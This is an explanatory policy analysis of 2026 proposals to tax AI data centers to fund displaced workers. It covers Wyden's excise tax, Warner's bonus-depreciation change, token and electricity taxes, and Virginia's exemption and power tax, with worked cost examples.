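The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes draft legislation that Wyden released on October 23. The main change was that he now presented the excise tax as a way to fund help for workers. He also released a second draft, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which set out new benefits. In August, the staff had asked the public how to use the money, saying only that Wyden's priority was direct aid to people harmed by the spread of AI.

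That draft would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits and make them last longer in downturns. It would create an allowance for jobseekers the current system doesn't cover, including gig workers. People displaced by AI could also receive "Transition Wages" while they study or retrain. Michael Bennet, Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, co-sponsor the worker draft. The announcement lists no co-sponsors or rate for the tax.

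The October announcement also changes the list of tax breaks companies would lose, adding research and development credits and leaving out real estate trusts. It presents the list as examples, though, so the draft may still cover the trusts. Adding the research credit makes the plan considerably tougher, because losing bonus depreciation only delays a company's deductions, while losing a $1 million credit permanently adds $1 million to its tax bill.

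Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the August plan and asked Wyden to add a tax on data centers' energy use. Roundtable Weekly, the newsletter of the real estate industry's lobbying group, complained that data center owners would have to write off their assets more slowly than owners of assets used for other purposes. This is a fair objection to Warner's plan too. Most industries can use bonus depreciation, so taking it away from one looks as much like a penalty as the end of a subsidy.

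### How a small tax on revenue can take all the profit

Four percent may seem low, but profit is usually only a small part of revenue. Lautz and colleagues calculate that a 4 percent gross receipts tax could take 40 percent of one company's profit and 200 percent of another's. The difference is the profit margin, the share of revenue left after costs. A data center with $100 million in revenue would owe $4 million whatever its margin:

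| Profit margin | Profit before the tax | Share of profit taken by a $4 million tax |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 million | 200% |
| 10% | $10 million | 40% |
| 15% | $15 million | 27% |
| 40% | $40 million | 10% |

At a 2 percent margin, the tax turns a $2 million profit into a $2 million loss. Companies can normally deduct an excise tax from their taxable income, so the net cost to profitable operators is somewhat lower than the table shows. At a 10 percent margin, the operator would owe the 21 percent corporate tax on $6 million instead of $10 million, saving $840,000. The two taxes together would take about 53 percent of its profit, up from 21 percent.

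*Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* (Michel 2026) applies a 3 percent rate to a model data center that cost $1 billion, has $220 million in annual revenue and earns a 15 percent margin. The tax comes to $6.6 million, or 20 percent of profit. It would raise total federal, state and local taxes from 24 to 44 percent of profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, and from 80 to 100 percent in Santa Clara County, California. Michel, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, leaves out the income tax deduction, which would lower the Santa Clara figure to about 96 percent, though few companies would build there at that rate either.

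Michel also argues that the tax would miss its target. Wyden's staff expect hyperscalers to pay most of it, but if those are the most profitable operators, the tax would take a smaller share of their profits than of a struggling competitor's. The exemption for small local operators only partly addresses this, since a mid-sized company that rents computers to a hyperscaler would still pay.

These calculations assume that the operator pays the whole tax out of profit, but it might raise prices instead. An operator with $100 million in revenue could keep its profit unchanged by charging about 4.2 percent more. Its American competitors would owe the tax too, so many operators could probably pass on much of it. The cost would then fall on cloud customers, including schools and small businesses as well as employers that are replacing staff.

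Contracts would partly determine who bears the cost of the tax. Wyden's staff note that a hyperscaler may agree to lease all of a data center's capacity for many years, even before it is built. If the rent is fixed, the operator would have to pay a new tax itself until the lease ended. Chip makers could also bear some of the cost if operators bought fewer chips and chip prices fell.

Workers could lose if companies invested less and productivity grew more slowly. That effect would probably be tiny under a plan like Warner's. Lautz and colleagues estimate that the disclosure bill would shrink the economy by less than 0.05 percent in the long run. The United States has no national data center tax that would show how the burden is split between owners, customers and workers, so claims that "the industry" would pay are partly guesswork.

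The kind of tax also affects which households pay. Individual and corporate income taxes fall most heavily on people with the highest incomes, while excise taxes are spread more evenly or take a larger share of income from people with low incomes, according to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes*. Warner's change works through the corporate income tax, so shareholders would probably bear more of it than of Wyden's excise tax.

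### Taxes on AI use and electricity

Sen. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24. His *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) says the companies benefiting most from AI should pay. Roll Call reported that he would impose three taxes on the largest technology companies: one on digital advertising revenue, one on AI use as measured by the data it generates, and one on AI firms' "excess profits".

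The money would go into an AI Horizon Fund overseen by a council of experts. Congress would put in $30 billion at the start, which the fund would repay over time, so help could begin before the taxes had raised much. Roll Call's report gives no tax rates, and Kelly's office did not immediately answer the publication's question about how much the taxes would raise each year.

The advertising tax has little to do with job losses, but it would reach companies already making money. The tax on AI use is more closely related to job losses, but AI use is difficult to measure. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, noticed that Kelly's bill puts a price on "computational processing" and defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. Ten kilobytes is around 1,700 words of plain text.

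Roll Call's description suggests that the tax would count only what a model produces. If so, a hobbyist making pictures could generate more tax than a company replacing its lawyers with AI. A two-megabyte picture would count as 200 units, while a one-line answer would count as a small fraction of a unit, even if the model spent an hour reviewing a long contract to produce it.

In Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer, praised the bill for being "paid for by the industry." But advertisers would probably bear some of the advertising tax through higher prices, just as cloud customers would bear some of Wyden's tax.

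Rep. Greg Casar of Texas would tax tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. He introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August with two other House Democrats (Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The tax rate would depend on the national unemployment rate (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes bills, puts the starting rates at about 2 percent on tokens and 3 percent on transactions. The revenue would pay for jobs in fields such as housing construction, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

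Casar's idea of tying the tax to unemployment is sensible in principle, since it would keep the tax low if mass unemployment never came. But the unemployment rate is a poor trigger, because it can hold steady while young people in occupations exposed to AI fall behind. It would also jump in a recession unrelated to AI, making AI companies pay more for job losses they hadn't caused.

Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic state senator in Michigan, wants a token tax that covers only commercial uses and pays for apprenticeships. The tax would exempt people who use AI at home, but not small businesses that use it to help their staff.

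Electricity is much easier to measure than tokens. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported that Warren proposed an excise tax in May on the energy that data centers use, along with a wealth tax and corporate tax changes. She would scale the energy tax so that the largest operators paid the most, according to Particle.news' *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections*.

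Rep. Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a specific version in August. It would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour at data centers with more than one megawatt of power capacity, and she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, Leddy reports. A data center drawing 100 megawatts all year would owe about $8.8 million.

Salinas would spend the money on public lands, affordable housing, infrastructure and hazardous waste. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026) would send a fifth to the federal fund for cleaning up toxic sites. A drafter could copy her tax and send the revenue to workers, but an electricity tax is the same whether the power is used to stream video or run AI. It also rewards companies for installing more efficient chips, which helps the grid but gradually reduces the revenue from each unit of AI work.

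### Whether AI needs its own tax

Many economists would not choose any of these taxes. Lautz and colleagues argue that existing taxes will capture the gains from AI. If AI companies become very profitable, they will owe corporate income tax, and their investors will owe capital gains tax when they sell their shares. If the benefits spread to other businesses and their employees, as they usually have with new technologies, the government will tax those profits and wages too. Michel adds that a revenue tax, unlike a profits tax, applies before anyone knows whether an investment will succeed.

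Critics respond that too much profit escapes existing taxes. Ramzanali cites figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group that favors higher taxes on corporations and the wealthy. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. ITEP puts Amazon's effective federal tax rate at 1.4 percent, Microsoft's at 2.4, Meta's at 3.6 and Alphabet's at 7.9, compared with a standard rate of 21 percent.

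These low rates partly reflect the timing of bonus depreciation, so companies should pay some of the missing tax when investment slows. Capital gains, however, can go permanently untaxed. If a founder dies holding shares that have grown from $1 million to $1 billion, the heirs can sell them at once and owe no income tax on that growth. Leddy reports that three ITEP researchers want Congress to tax such gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs.

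Another argument for changing the tax code is that it favors machines over workers. Taxes on labor provide about three-quarters of federal revenue, according to a 2026 Brookings paper by Korinek and Lockwood that Ramzanali cites. Ramzanali also cites *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, a 2020 paper by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, for the claim that the law taxes capital more lightly than labor.

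Suppose a clerk earns $50,000. The employer also owes 7.65 percent in payroll tax, so the clerk costs $53,825. If an AI service can do the work for $52,000, the employer saves $1,825 by switching. Without the payroll tax, the clerk would have been $2,000 cheaper than the AI service. The tax has led the employer to replace someone who could do the job at a lower cost. (Payroll taxes do earn workers retirement benefits, so they aren't purely a penalty on employment.)

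A data center tax would do little about this. If computing makes up half the price of the AI service, and the data center passes on all of a 4 percent gross receipts tax, the service becomes about $1,080 more expensive, but the employer still saves about $740 by replacing the clerk. Cutting the payroll tax would help the clerk more directly, but it would reduce government revenue and leave less for training.

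Both camps say they want a neutral tax code. Lautz and colleagues mean that businesses should be able to deduct the full cost of investments, as they already deduct wages. The ITEP researchers mean that depreciation rules should put AI on roughly the same footing as labor. The first group compares how businesses deduct the two costs, while the second compares how much tax the government collects on each. Someone more convinced by the second comparison has a reason to support Warner's change, though it would correct only a small part of the difference in tax.

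The economists Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that lawmakers should first decide what an AI tax is for, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use can't raise much money. They think a tax on the computing power used to train models would discourage better models and raise less as training became more efficient. A token tax would fall on both productive and wasteful uses and spread its costs across the economy. A tax on windfall profits wouldn't discourage the underlying investment, but such profits are hard to identify and may be years away. Gordon and Patel would prefer to tax income from capital more effectively, whether or not it comes from AI.

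Gordon and Patel also cast doubt on a common argument for AI taxes, Ramzanali's warning that federal revenue will fall if AI shifts income from wages to capital. They describe a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI improves the federal budget in every scenario, reducing projected debt three decades from now by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP. The reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to the people at the top.

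Even in the study's best case, debt rises from 101 percent of GDP today to about 126 percent by 2056, so AI would not solve the government's budget problem. But the Treasury could collect more income tax because of AI even while many workers did badly, which weakens the case for an AI tax as a way to protect federal revenue. Whether to help displaced workers would remain an open question, because the extra revenue would go into the general budget and Congress would have to decide to spend some of it on them.

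### How Warner's choice compares

Warner wants to raise money and says he doesn't want to slow AI. Given those aims, withdrawing bonus depreciation has a clear advantage over taxing revenue. The deduction saves a company money right away only if it has taxable income, so an operator that is losing money would give up little, while profitable hyperscalers would pay the most. No company would face a 200 percent tax on a thin profit, and the government wouldn't need to count tokens or guess what a company would have charged itself for computing.

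Losing the tax break alone is also unlikely to stop construction. Wyden's staff put hyperscalers' data center spending at roughly $700 billion this year. According to Leddy, Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who opposes blocking data centers, thinks companies will build them without all the subsidies. Even some Republicans want to take tax breaks away from data centers. Sen. Bernie Moreno of Ohio would impose a federal tax equal to any state or local tax incentive a data center receives (Bramwell, 2026, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*).

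The choice works much less well as a way of charging for lost jobs. A data center that helps doctors would be taxed the same as one that replaces clerks, and an employer that replaced staff using foreign servers would pay nothing. Revenue would also depend on purchases of new equipment, which may peak before job losses do, because companies usually install servers before their customers learn how to do without staff. If construction slowed in 2029 while employers were still finding new uses for the machines, the Fund would receive less money just as more people needed it.

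Some of the companies Warner wants to charge could benefit a little. Withdrawing the tax break makes new capacity more expensive, and if companies then build less, the price of computing will rise. Companies that bought servers in 2025 and 2026 with the full deduction could charge those higher prices without having paid any more for their machines. Wyden's excise tax would apply to these companies, because it taxes revenue from servers already running.

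A drafter who wants to keep the tax on data centers could therefore combine Warner's change with a small annual charge. Wyden's charge would raise steady revenue but could wipe out the profits of weaker operators. An electricity tax at Salinas's rate would be simpler to collect, but it would also apply whether or not an operator makes a profit. It would raise about $1.76 billion a year by her estimate and would continue to raise money after the construction boom ended.

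## Deciding whether Washington, the state or the county collects

A data center owes taxes to the federal government, its state and its county, and each can tax a different part of the business. The fund bill uses the federal income tax, which applies to profit. Congress can also tax products such as electricity, but it has no practical way to tax land or equipment, because the Constitution would require it to divide the tax among the states by population. In Virginia, the state taxes income, counties and cities tax property, and both share the sales tax, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026).

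| Tax | Who collects it | What the bill depends on | When the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | Federal and state governments | Profit | In profitable years |
| Sales tax | State, with a local share | Price of equipment | Once, at purchase |
| Electricity tax | State, in Virginia's case | Kilowatt-hours used | Every month |
| Property tax | County or city | Value of equipment, buildings and land | Every year |

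A sales tax, like Warner's change to depreciation, raises money mainly while companies are buying equipment. Electricity and property taxes keep raising money after construction slows, and they cover servers already installed.

Higher state and local taxes on data centers also reduce federal revenue a little, because companies deduct those taxes as business costs. A profitable operator that pays Virginia an extra $1 million owes about $210,000 less in federal income tax.

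### Host counties and the places losing jobs

A county can tax only property within its borders, and it normally spends the money on its own residents. Loudoun County expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centers this year (Sowers, 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*), or around $3,000 per resident. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire* puts the industry's share of the county's tax revenue at 40 percent and quotes the county's economic development director calling data centers "the reason we were building schools and keeping taxes low."

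Few places get as much revenue from data centers as Loudoun. JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, found that data centers provided between 1 and 31 percent of local revenue in five Virginia localities where the industry was already well established, according to the Fredericksburg Free Press. A county without data centers gets nothing from a local tax on them, even if its insurance offices and call centers have stopped hiring.

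The job losses are distributed differently from the data centers. In the Stanford payroll data, employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations fell least in the South, which includes Virginia. If every county taxed its data centers and retrained its own residents, much of the money would go to places where AI had done relatively little harm.

A state can correct some of this. Virginia, for example, could tax data centers in Loudoun and train office clerks in Roanoke. But it can't tax a data center in Ohio, and its legislators have little reason to help an analyst in New York whose employer uses servers in Virginia. The federal government can collect in every state and spend wherever workers need help, so it is best placed to collect the tax for a national worker fund. Whether the money reaches those workers would still depend on how the Fund divides it among local areas.

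### Virginia's sales tax exemption

Virginia has taxed data centers lightly to attract them. Operators that promise the state a minimum level of investment and hiring pay no sales tax on computers and related software, cooling equipment or backup generators. Their tenants can qualify too. The exemption also covers replacements, so a company saves again each time it buys new servers, typically about every five years.

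In the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, companies reported $33.2 billion in exempt purchases and $1.94 billion in tax savings, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation. They saved about 5.9 percent, or $5,900 on $100,000 worth of servers. The exemption permanently reduces a company's taxes, whereas federal bonus depreciation mostly delays them.

When lawmakers renewed the exemption in 2016, they expected it to cost $56.6 million in fiscal 2021, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia data center tax exemption*. The tax savings reported for 2025 were 34 times that amount. The institute, which criticizes the exemption, says five companies received 82 percent of the benefit.

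JLARC gives a lower annual cost because it averages over several years. Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) reported that JLARC's November 2026 review put companies' savings at $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 through 2025. The business that the exemption attracted generated $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents for every dollar companies saved. Those five years of savings made up 60 percent of all the state business incentives JLARC counted over a decade.

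The 22 cents leaves out property taxes, which go to counties and cities. The Department of Taxation's report includes them and reaches a much more favorable result. It projects that investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will generate $5.3 billion in state and local taxes over five years, compared with $3.2 billion in savings for the companies. But about two-thirds of that revenue, $3.6 billion, would go to local governments, while the state gives up most of the sales tax. A state senator trying to balance the budget and a Loudoun supervisor could therefore disagree about whether the exemption is worth keeping.

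### The fight over repeal

In February 2026, the Virginia Senate proposed ending the state's data center tax exemption in 2027, eight years ahead of schedule (Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026)). The House of Delegates wanted to extend it with new restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) called this the biggest tax difference between the two chambers' budgets. Democrats led both chambers, so the dispute was largely within one party.

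Governor Abigail Spanberger, also a Democrat, opposed this. According to Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax*, she was concerned that ending the exemption before 2035 could damage Virginia's reputation as a stable place to invest. The argument has some force, because a company that builds in Virginia for a promised tax break can't move the building if the state ends the break early, and the next company may demand better terms or avoid the state.

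By mid-June, the Senate was offering to keep the exemption and charge data centers for their diesel generators instead, at $35 to $45 per kilowatt of output depending on capacity and emissions (Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026)). The final compromise, which taxed electricity, passed the Senate 23–16 and the House 71–22 on June 22, about a week before a partial government shutdown would have begun. Spanberger signed the budget on June 30, and the sales tax exemption stayed in place through 2035.

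### A tax on data center electricity

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data centers 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 1, 2026 through June 30, 2028. It applies to every data center with equipment for at least one megawatt of power and cooling, whether or not the data center runs AI, except facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications services.

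Different companies may own, operate and occupy the same building, so the law taxes whichever one is responsible for the electricity account. That company can try to recover the money from its tenants. Operators that generate their own power owe the tax on that power too, so they can't avoid it by installing gas turbines. The first collection, in September, covered the period since July 1.

For a data center with a maximum load of 100 megawatts that runs at 90 percent of that load on average, the yearly bill works out as follows:

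- 100 megawatts × 90 percent = 90,000 kilowatts
- 90,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours = 788.4 million kilowatt-hours
- 788.4 million kilowatt-hours × $0.011 = about $8.7 million

Donnellan (2026) gives the same figure in *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs*. At full load all year, the bill would be about $9.6 million. For a profitable operator, the federal deduction reduces the net cost of the $8.7 million bill to about $6.9 million.

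The exemption is still worth considerably more than the tax costs. If this data center buys $1 billion of exempt equipment, it saves about $59 million in sales tax and pays about $17 million in electricity tax over two years. Donnellan, an analyst at the data center research and certification company Uptime Institute, also thinks the tax is unlikely to outweigh Virginia's incentives.

Lawmakers expect $600 million a year, or $1.2 billion over the two-year budget. The state must refund anything above that, less administrative costs, in proportion to what each operator paid. Collecting $600 million would take 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which Donnellan converts into an average load of about 6.2 gigawatts. Virginia's data centers needed about 5 gigawatts of generating capacity when JLARC studied them in 2024, according to VACo's *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive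 Impacts to Virginia Economy*. Even a constant 5-gigawatt load would bring in only about $480 million a year, so the budget relies on growth since then.

Once collections pass the cap, the state gets no more money when data centers use more electricity. If data centers used 70 billion kilowatt-hours, they would pay $770 million and get about $170 million back. The 100-megawatt operator's bill would fall from $8.7 million to about $6.8 million. A cap like this reassures companies, but it would suit a worker fund poorly because revenue would stop rising while AI use kept growing.

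### Henrico and Prince William counties

Henrico County, outside Richmond, used a low tax to attract data centers and later raised it. In 2017, the county cut its tax on their computer equipment from $3.50 to $0.40 per $100 of assessed value. WTVR's *Henrico slashes tax rates for data centers, hoping to attract business* (2017) described this as the best treatment in any Virginia locality with more than 25,000 people. The county manager, John Vithoulkas, said the industry would bring high-paying jobs and continuing investment.

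By 2024, Henrico had 16 data centers. In April 2025, its supervisors unanimously approved a budget that raised the rate to $2.60. On $1 billion of equipment, the annual tax rises from $4 million to $26 million, three times the electricity tax on the 100-megawatt site above. According to Henrico County's *Henrico's proposed budget offers sweeping tax relief for homeowners, businesses* (2025), the new rate is still below the state average of $3.09 and at least a dollar below comparable rates in northern Virginia.

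Prince William County, in northern Virginia, started from a higher equipment tax rate. Its supervisors voted 7–1 to raise it from $2.15 to $3.70, while lowering the real estate tax rate to 92 cents per $100, according to Inside Towers. A year later they raised the equipment rate again, to $4.15.

| Fiscal year | Henrico, tax per $100 of equipment | Prince William, tax per $100 of equipment |
|---|---|---|
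| 2024 | $0.40 | $2.15 |
| 2025 | $0.40 | $3.70 |
| 2026 | $2.60 | $4.15 |

Henrico's 2025 tax increase on data centers was nearly five times as large as Prince William's in dollars per $100, but Prince William expected more new revenue. WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025) reported an estimate of $18 million for Prince William, compared with Henrico's $13.6 million. Those figures imply about $4 billion of taxable equipment in Prince William and $600 million in Henrico. A small rate increase can raise a lot of money in counties that already have many data centers, but a county trying to attract its first one has almost nothing to tax.

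### What the money pays for

None of these taxes sets money aside for retraining. Revenue from Virginia's electricity tax goes into the general fund, which pays for ordinary state services. Legislators could spend some of it on training through the normal budget, but the tax law doesn't require them to.

Henrico used the increase in its equipment tax to cover part of $18.3 million in tax relief for homeowners, vehicle owners and businesses. It funds its affordable housing program separately, from the real estate taxes that data centers pay. The county started a housing trust fund in 2024 with $60 million in unbudgeted revenue from its data centers (Axios' *Henrico's $60M plan to transform affordable housing* (2024)). The fund helps first-time buyers with incomes between 60 and 120 percent of the area's median. One buyer, a single mother studying for a nursing degree, received help with her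 down payment, according to Royal Examiner's *As Virginia Officials Weigh Data Center Pushback*.

In Prince William, the first increase helped limit the rise in the average homeowner's tax bill to $26. Chesterfield County proposed in August 2026 to use data center revenue to lower its car tax (Shaw (2026), in *Chesterfield proposes using data center revenue to lower car taxes*). These are sensible choices for officials whose voters live near the data centers. Almost everyone in the county would notice a lower car tax, while a training program would help a much smaller group, many of whom may not know that AI contributed to their difficulties.

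Henrico's housing fund is still a useful model for drafters, because the county tied a particular tax to a particular purpose and residents can see what they get from it. A county could do the same for training, but it would be helping its own residents, regardless of where AI had cost people jobs.

### What the tax breaks buy

At least 38 states offer tax incentives specifically for data centers, according to *2026 tax preference review* (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026). Supporters argue that a state without these incentives loses investment, construction work and decades of property tax to its neighbors. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for large online businesses, told Texas senators in July that the state's competitive tax climate attracts data centers and AI investment.

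Competition of this kind can leave every state worse off. Suppose Virginia and Ohio would each collect $50 million in sales tax on a new data center. If both waive the tax to win the project, the company builds where it would have built anyway, and neither state gets the $50 million. The same thing can happen between counties, but five localities around Fredericksburg avoided undercutting one another by agreeing on a rate of $1.25 per $100 of equipment. Similarly, a company can't escape a federal tax by choosing another state, although it could still build abroad.

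Data centers create many temporary jobs but few permanent ones. According to JLARC's 2024 study, the industry supported 74,000 jobs in Virginia, mostly in construction. Companies using the exemption reported 7,955 direct jobs in fiscal 2024. That is about 23 for each of the state's roughly 340 data centers, though the true average is probably higher because not every operator uses the exemption and the count may omit contractors. In Georgia, researchers counted 5,471 operations jobs and 63 active data centers, or about 87 jobs per site (WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*). The industry also supported 28,350 construction-related jobs there in 2025.

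The tax cost per permanent job can be very high. According to Whitaker and colleagues, data centers in the Seattle area saved $42.4 million in tax and reported adding 53 jobs at family-supporting wages. That is $800,000 per job. Virginia companies saved $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025 and reported 1,610 new jobs, or $1.2 million per new job. Because the exemption also covers replacement equipment at older sites, it is fairer to divide by all 9,395 direct jobs, which gives about $207,000 per job for the year. Even at that figure, a state that mainly wanted jobs could find cheaper ways to get them.

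However, Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd-best* (2026) reported that the exemption had produced more jobs per $1 million than any other state incentive except grants. Those estimates include construction and other indirect jobs, and they seem to be falling. JLARC once credited the exemption with 84 jobs per $1 million, according to excerpts in *Primary documents*, but its latest review found 29 (Scott (2026), in *JLARC*). The methods may differ, but a drop would make sense if companies were spending more on AI chips without hiring more people to look after them.

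The strongest case for the exemption is the tax base, and it depends on how much investment would have come without a tax break. The Virginia Department of Taxation uses a 2019 JLARC estimate that 90 percent of the investment would have gone elsewhere. The Georgia study found that 70 percent of construction there would have happened anyway, which means only 30 percent depended on the tax break. Applying different shares to the department's own revenue projections changes the answer completely:

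| Share of investment that depends on the exemption | Net revenue with the exemption | Revenue without it | Gain or loss from the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.1 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.3 billion gain |
| 75% | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion | About zero |
| 30% | $2.1 billion | $6.0 billion | $3.9 billion loss |

These figures cover state and local taxes over five years on investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025. Virginia comes out ahead only if at least three-quarters of the investment would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Georgia's share may not apply to Virginia, and a later JLARC analysis used a figure as high as 100 percent. But the 2019 estimate predates the AI boom, and companies now struggling to find power and land for data centers may care less about a 5.9 percent discount on equipment.

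### Virginia after the compromise

The industry used to defend its Virginia tax breaks by threatening to build elsewhere. That threat has weakened because other states are also considering restrictions, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. When Texas created its exemption thirteen years ago, it expected the tax break to cost at most $14 million over a two-year budget. It now expects to lose more than $3 billion in 2028–29 (Gainey, 2026, *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits*). Several Texas senators favored repeal at a July hearing, where legislators also discussed whether to honor exemptions already granted, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Governor Greg Abbott has proposed ending the exemption. In Washington State, Governor Bob Ferguson wants to eliminate the last remaining exemption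 for new data centers.

The share of Virginia voters comfortable with a data center in their community fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent by 2026, according to polling cited in The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia data center tax break*.

Virginia's electricity tax shows that a state can pass a substantial tax on data centers, but it is still unclear how much construction, if any, the tax has driven to other states. Operators first paid it in September, and a company partway through construction can't easily leave. If developers build elsewhere over the next few years, the tax will be only one possible reason, along with power shortages and local opposition.

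The sales tax exemption may not last until 2035. Senators promised to keep fighting it after the June vote. At a tense legislative meeting about it in October, Vivian Watts, who chairs the House's tax committee, said "we have leverage we never had before" (Kutner, 2026, *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting*). Two weeks later, JLARC reported that the state recovers only 22 cents on the dollar.

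A group of twelve legislators must recommend by December 15 what to do next. Its tasks, according to the Virginia House Appropriations Committee's *Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy*, include evaluating AI's effect on employment and recommending ways to raise revenue from data centers. The law doesn't require the group to connect the two, but the group could. For example, setting aside 5 percent of the electricity tax would provide up to $30 million a year to retrain Virginia workers without waiting for Congress.

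## Writing the tax rule and working out what it costs a company

Warner's fund bill changes the federal income tax in one section of about three pages and leaves state and local taxes unchanged. In the U.S. Senate text, that section adds AI data centers to a list of property that can't receive bonus depreciation. Its heading, "Exempting AI data centers from bonus depreciation," is easy to misread because an exemption in tax law usually means paying less, and some automated summaries have wrongly described the bill as expanding the tax break.

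Without the bill, the tax break has no end date. In January, the IRS (2026) confirmed that companies have a permanent 100 percent deduction for the cost of eligible equipment acquired after January 19, 2025. An older, lower percentage applies if the company had signed a binding contract for the equipment by that date. Eligible equipment is broadly anything with a tax write-off period of 20 years or less, plus software. Servers, network gear and much of the power and cooling equipment qualify, but the building's shell does not.

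### The addition to the list

The list is paragraph (9) of section 168(k) of the tax code. An edition on GovInfo, the government's document site, shows two entries, one for property that regulated utilities use in their business and one for certain dealers, mainly car dealers, that borrow money to stock their lots. Warner would add a third, for "any property used in an AI data center."

The businesses already excluded from bonus depreciation get a tax benefit in exchange. *Bonus depreciation proposed regulations* (Burton, 2020) explains that utilities gave up bonus depreciation in 2017 in return for an exemption from a new limit on deducting interest. Dealers lose it only if they have used a similar exemption for their loans. Warner therefore has a precedent for excluding a whole kind of business, but the AI data center industry could fairly point out that the others were compensated and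 it would not be.

The new entry is also broader than the one for utilities, which covers only property "primarily used" in a utility business, because Warner left out "primarily". If a backup generator served an AI data center and the office building next door, its owner could lose the tax break on the whole generator. The entry also covers ordinary equipment, so if a building used a quarter of its space for AI, the servers in the other three-quarters would lose bonus depreciation too.

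### The cost of losing bonus depreciation

Losing bonus depreciation delays a company's tax savings without reducing their total. To put a price on the delay, suppose a profitable company buys $1 billion worth of servers, pays tax at 21 percent and has to use the standard five-year schedule for computers:

| Year | Share of price deducted | Tax saved under the fund bill | Tax saved with bonus depreciation |
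|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $42.0 million | $210 million |
| 2 | 32% | $67.2 million | 0 |
| 3 | 19.2% | $40.3 million | 0 |
| 4 | 11.52% | $24.2 million | 0 |
| 5 | 11.52% | $24.2 million | 0 |
| 6 | 5.76% | $12.1 million | 0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **$210 million** | **$210 million** |

The percentages come from a tax code formula that Counsel Stack's *Accelerated cost recovery system* reproduces. Equal deductions over five years would be 20 percent a year. The formula doubles that rate, so each year the company deducts 40 percent of the cost it hasn't yet deducted. It switches to equal deductions over the remaining years once those would be larger. The schedule normally treats equipment as if it entered use halfway through the first year, which cuts the first deduction from 40 to 20 percent and pushes the last half-year of deductions into year six.

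In the first year, the company owes $168 million more than it would under current law, and it recovers that amount over the next five years. At a discount rate of 7 percent, which treats $1.07 next year as worth $1 today, the six smaller savings are worth about $187 million. The delay therefore costs the company about $23 million, or 2.3 percent of the price of the servers.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate. A company that borrows at 4 percent would lose about $14 million, while a start-up that pays 10 percent would lose about $31 million. The rule would therefore be harder on a fast-growing company with expensive debt than on Microsoft or Alphabet, provided each had enough profit to use the full deduction.

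Some start-ups would lose nothing, because a company can already decline bonus depreciation for a whole class of equipment, and a start-up that expects to become profitable later might do so anyway.

After federal tax, the cost to even a profitable company is only about half of what Virginia's sales tax exemption saves it on the same purchase.

The Tax Foundation warns that denying AI data centers this deduction may drive investment overseas. The cost is probably too small to move most projects, and moving abroad would not restore the deduction. Equipment used mainly outside the United States is already ineligible for bonus depreciation and must be depreciated on a slower schedule. American sites would lose an advantage over foreign ones, so a company almost indifferent between Virginia and Ontario might choose Ontario. It would do so for Ontario's power, land or local tax breaks, since its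 American tax deductions would be no faster there.

### Which buildings count

Besides meeting the GPU and 20 percent requirements, an AI data center under the fund bill must be a permanent or semipermanent structure, or a group of them. It must be dedicated both to housing and running computing and network equipment and to "providing data storage, processing, and transport services."

The word "dedicated" protects many ordinary businesses. A hospital with a room full of GPUs would probably keep its tax break, because the building is dedicated to treating patients. The rule is less clear for a company that builds a data center purely for its own use. The IRS could say that the site provides services to the rest of the company, while the company could argue that a site without customers doesn't provide services.

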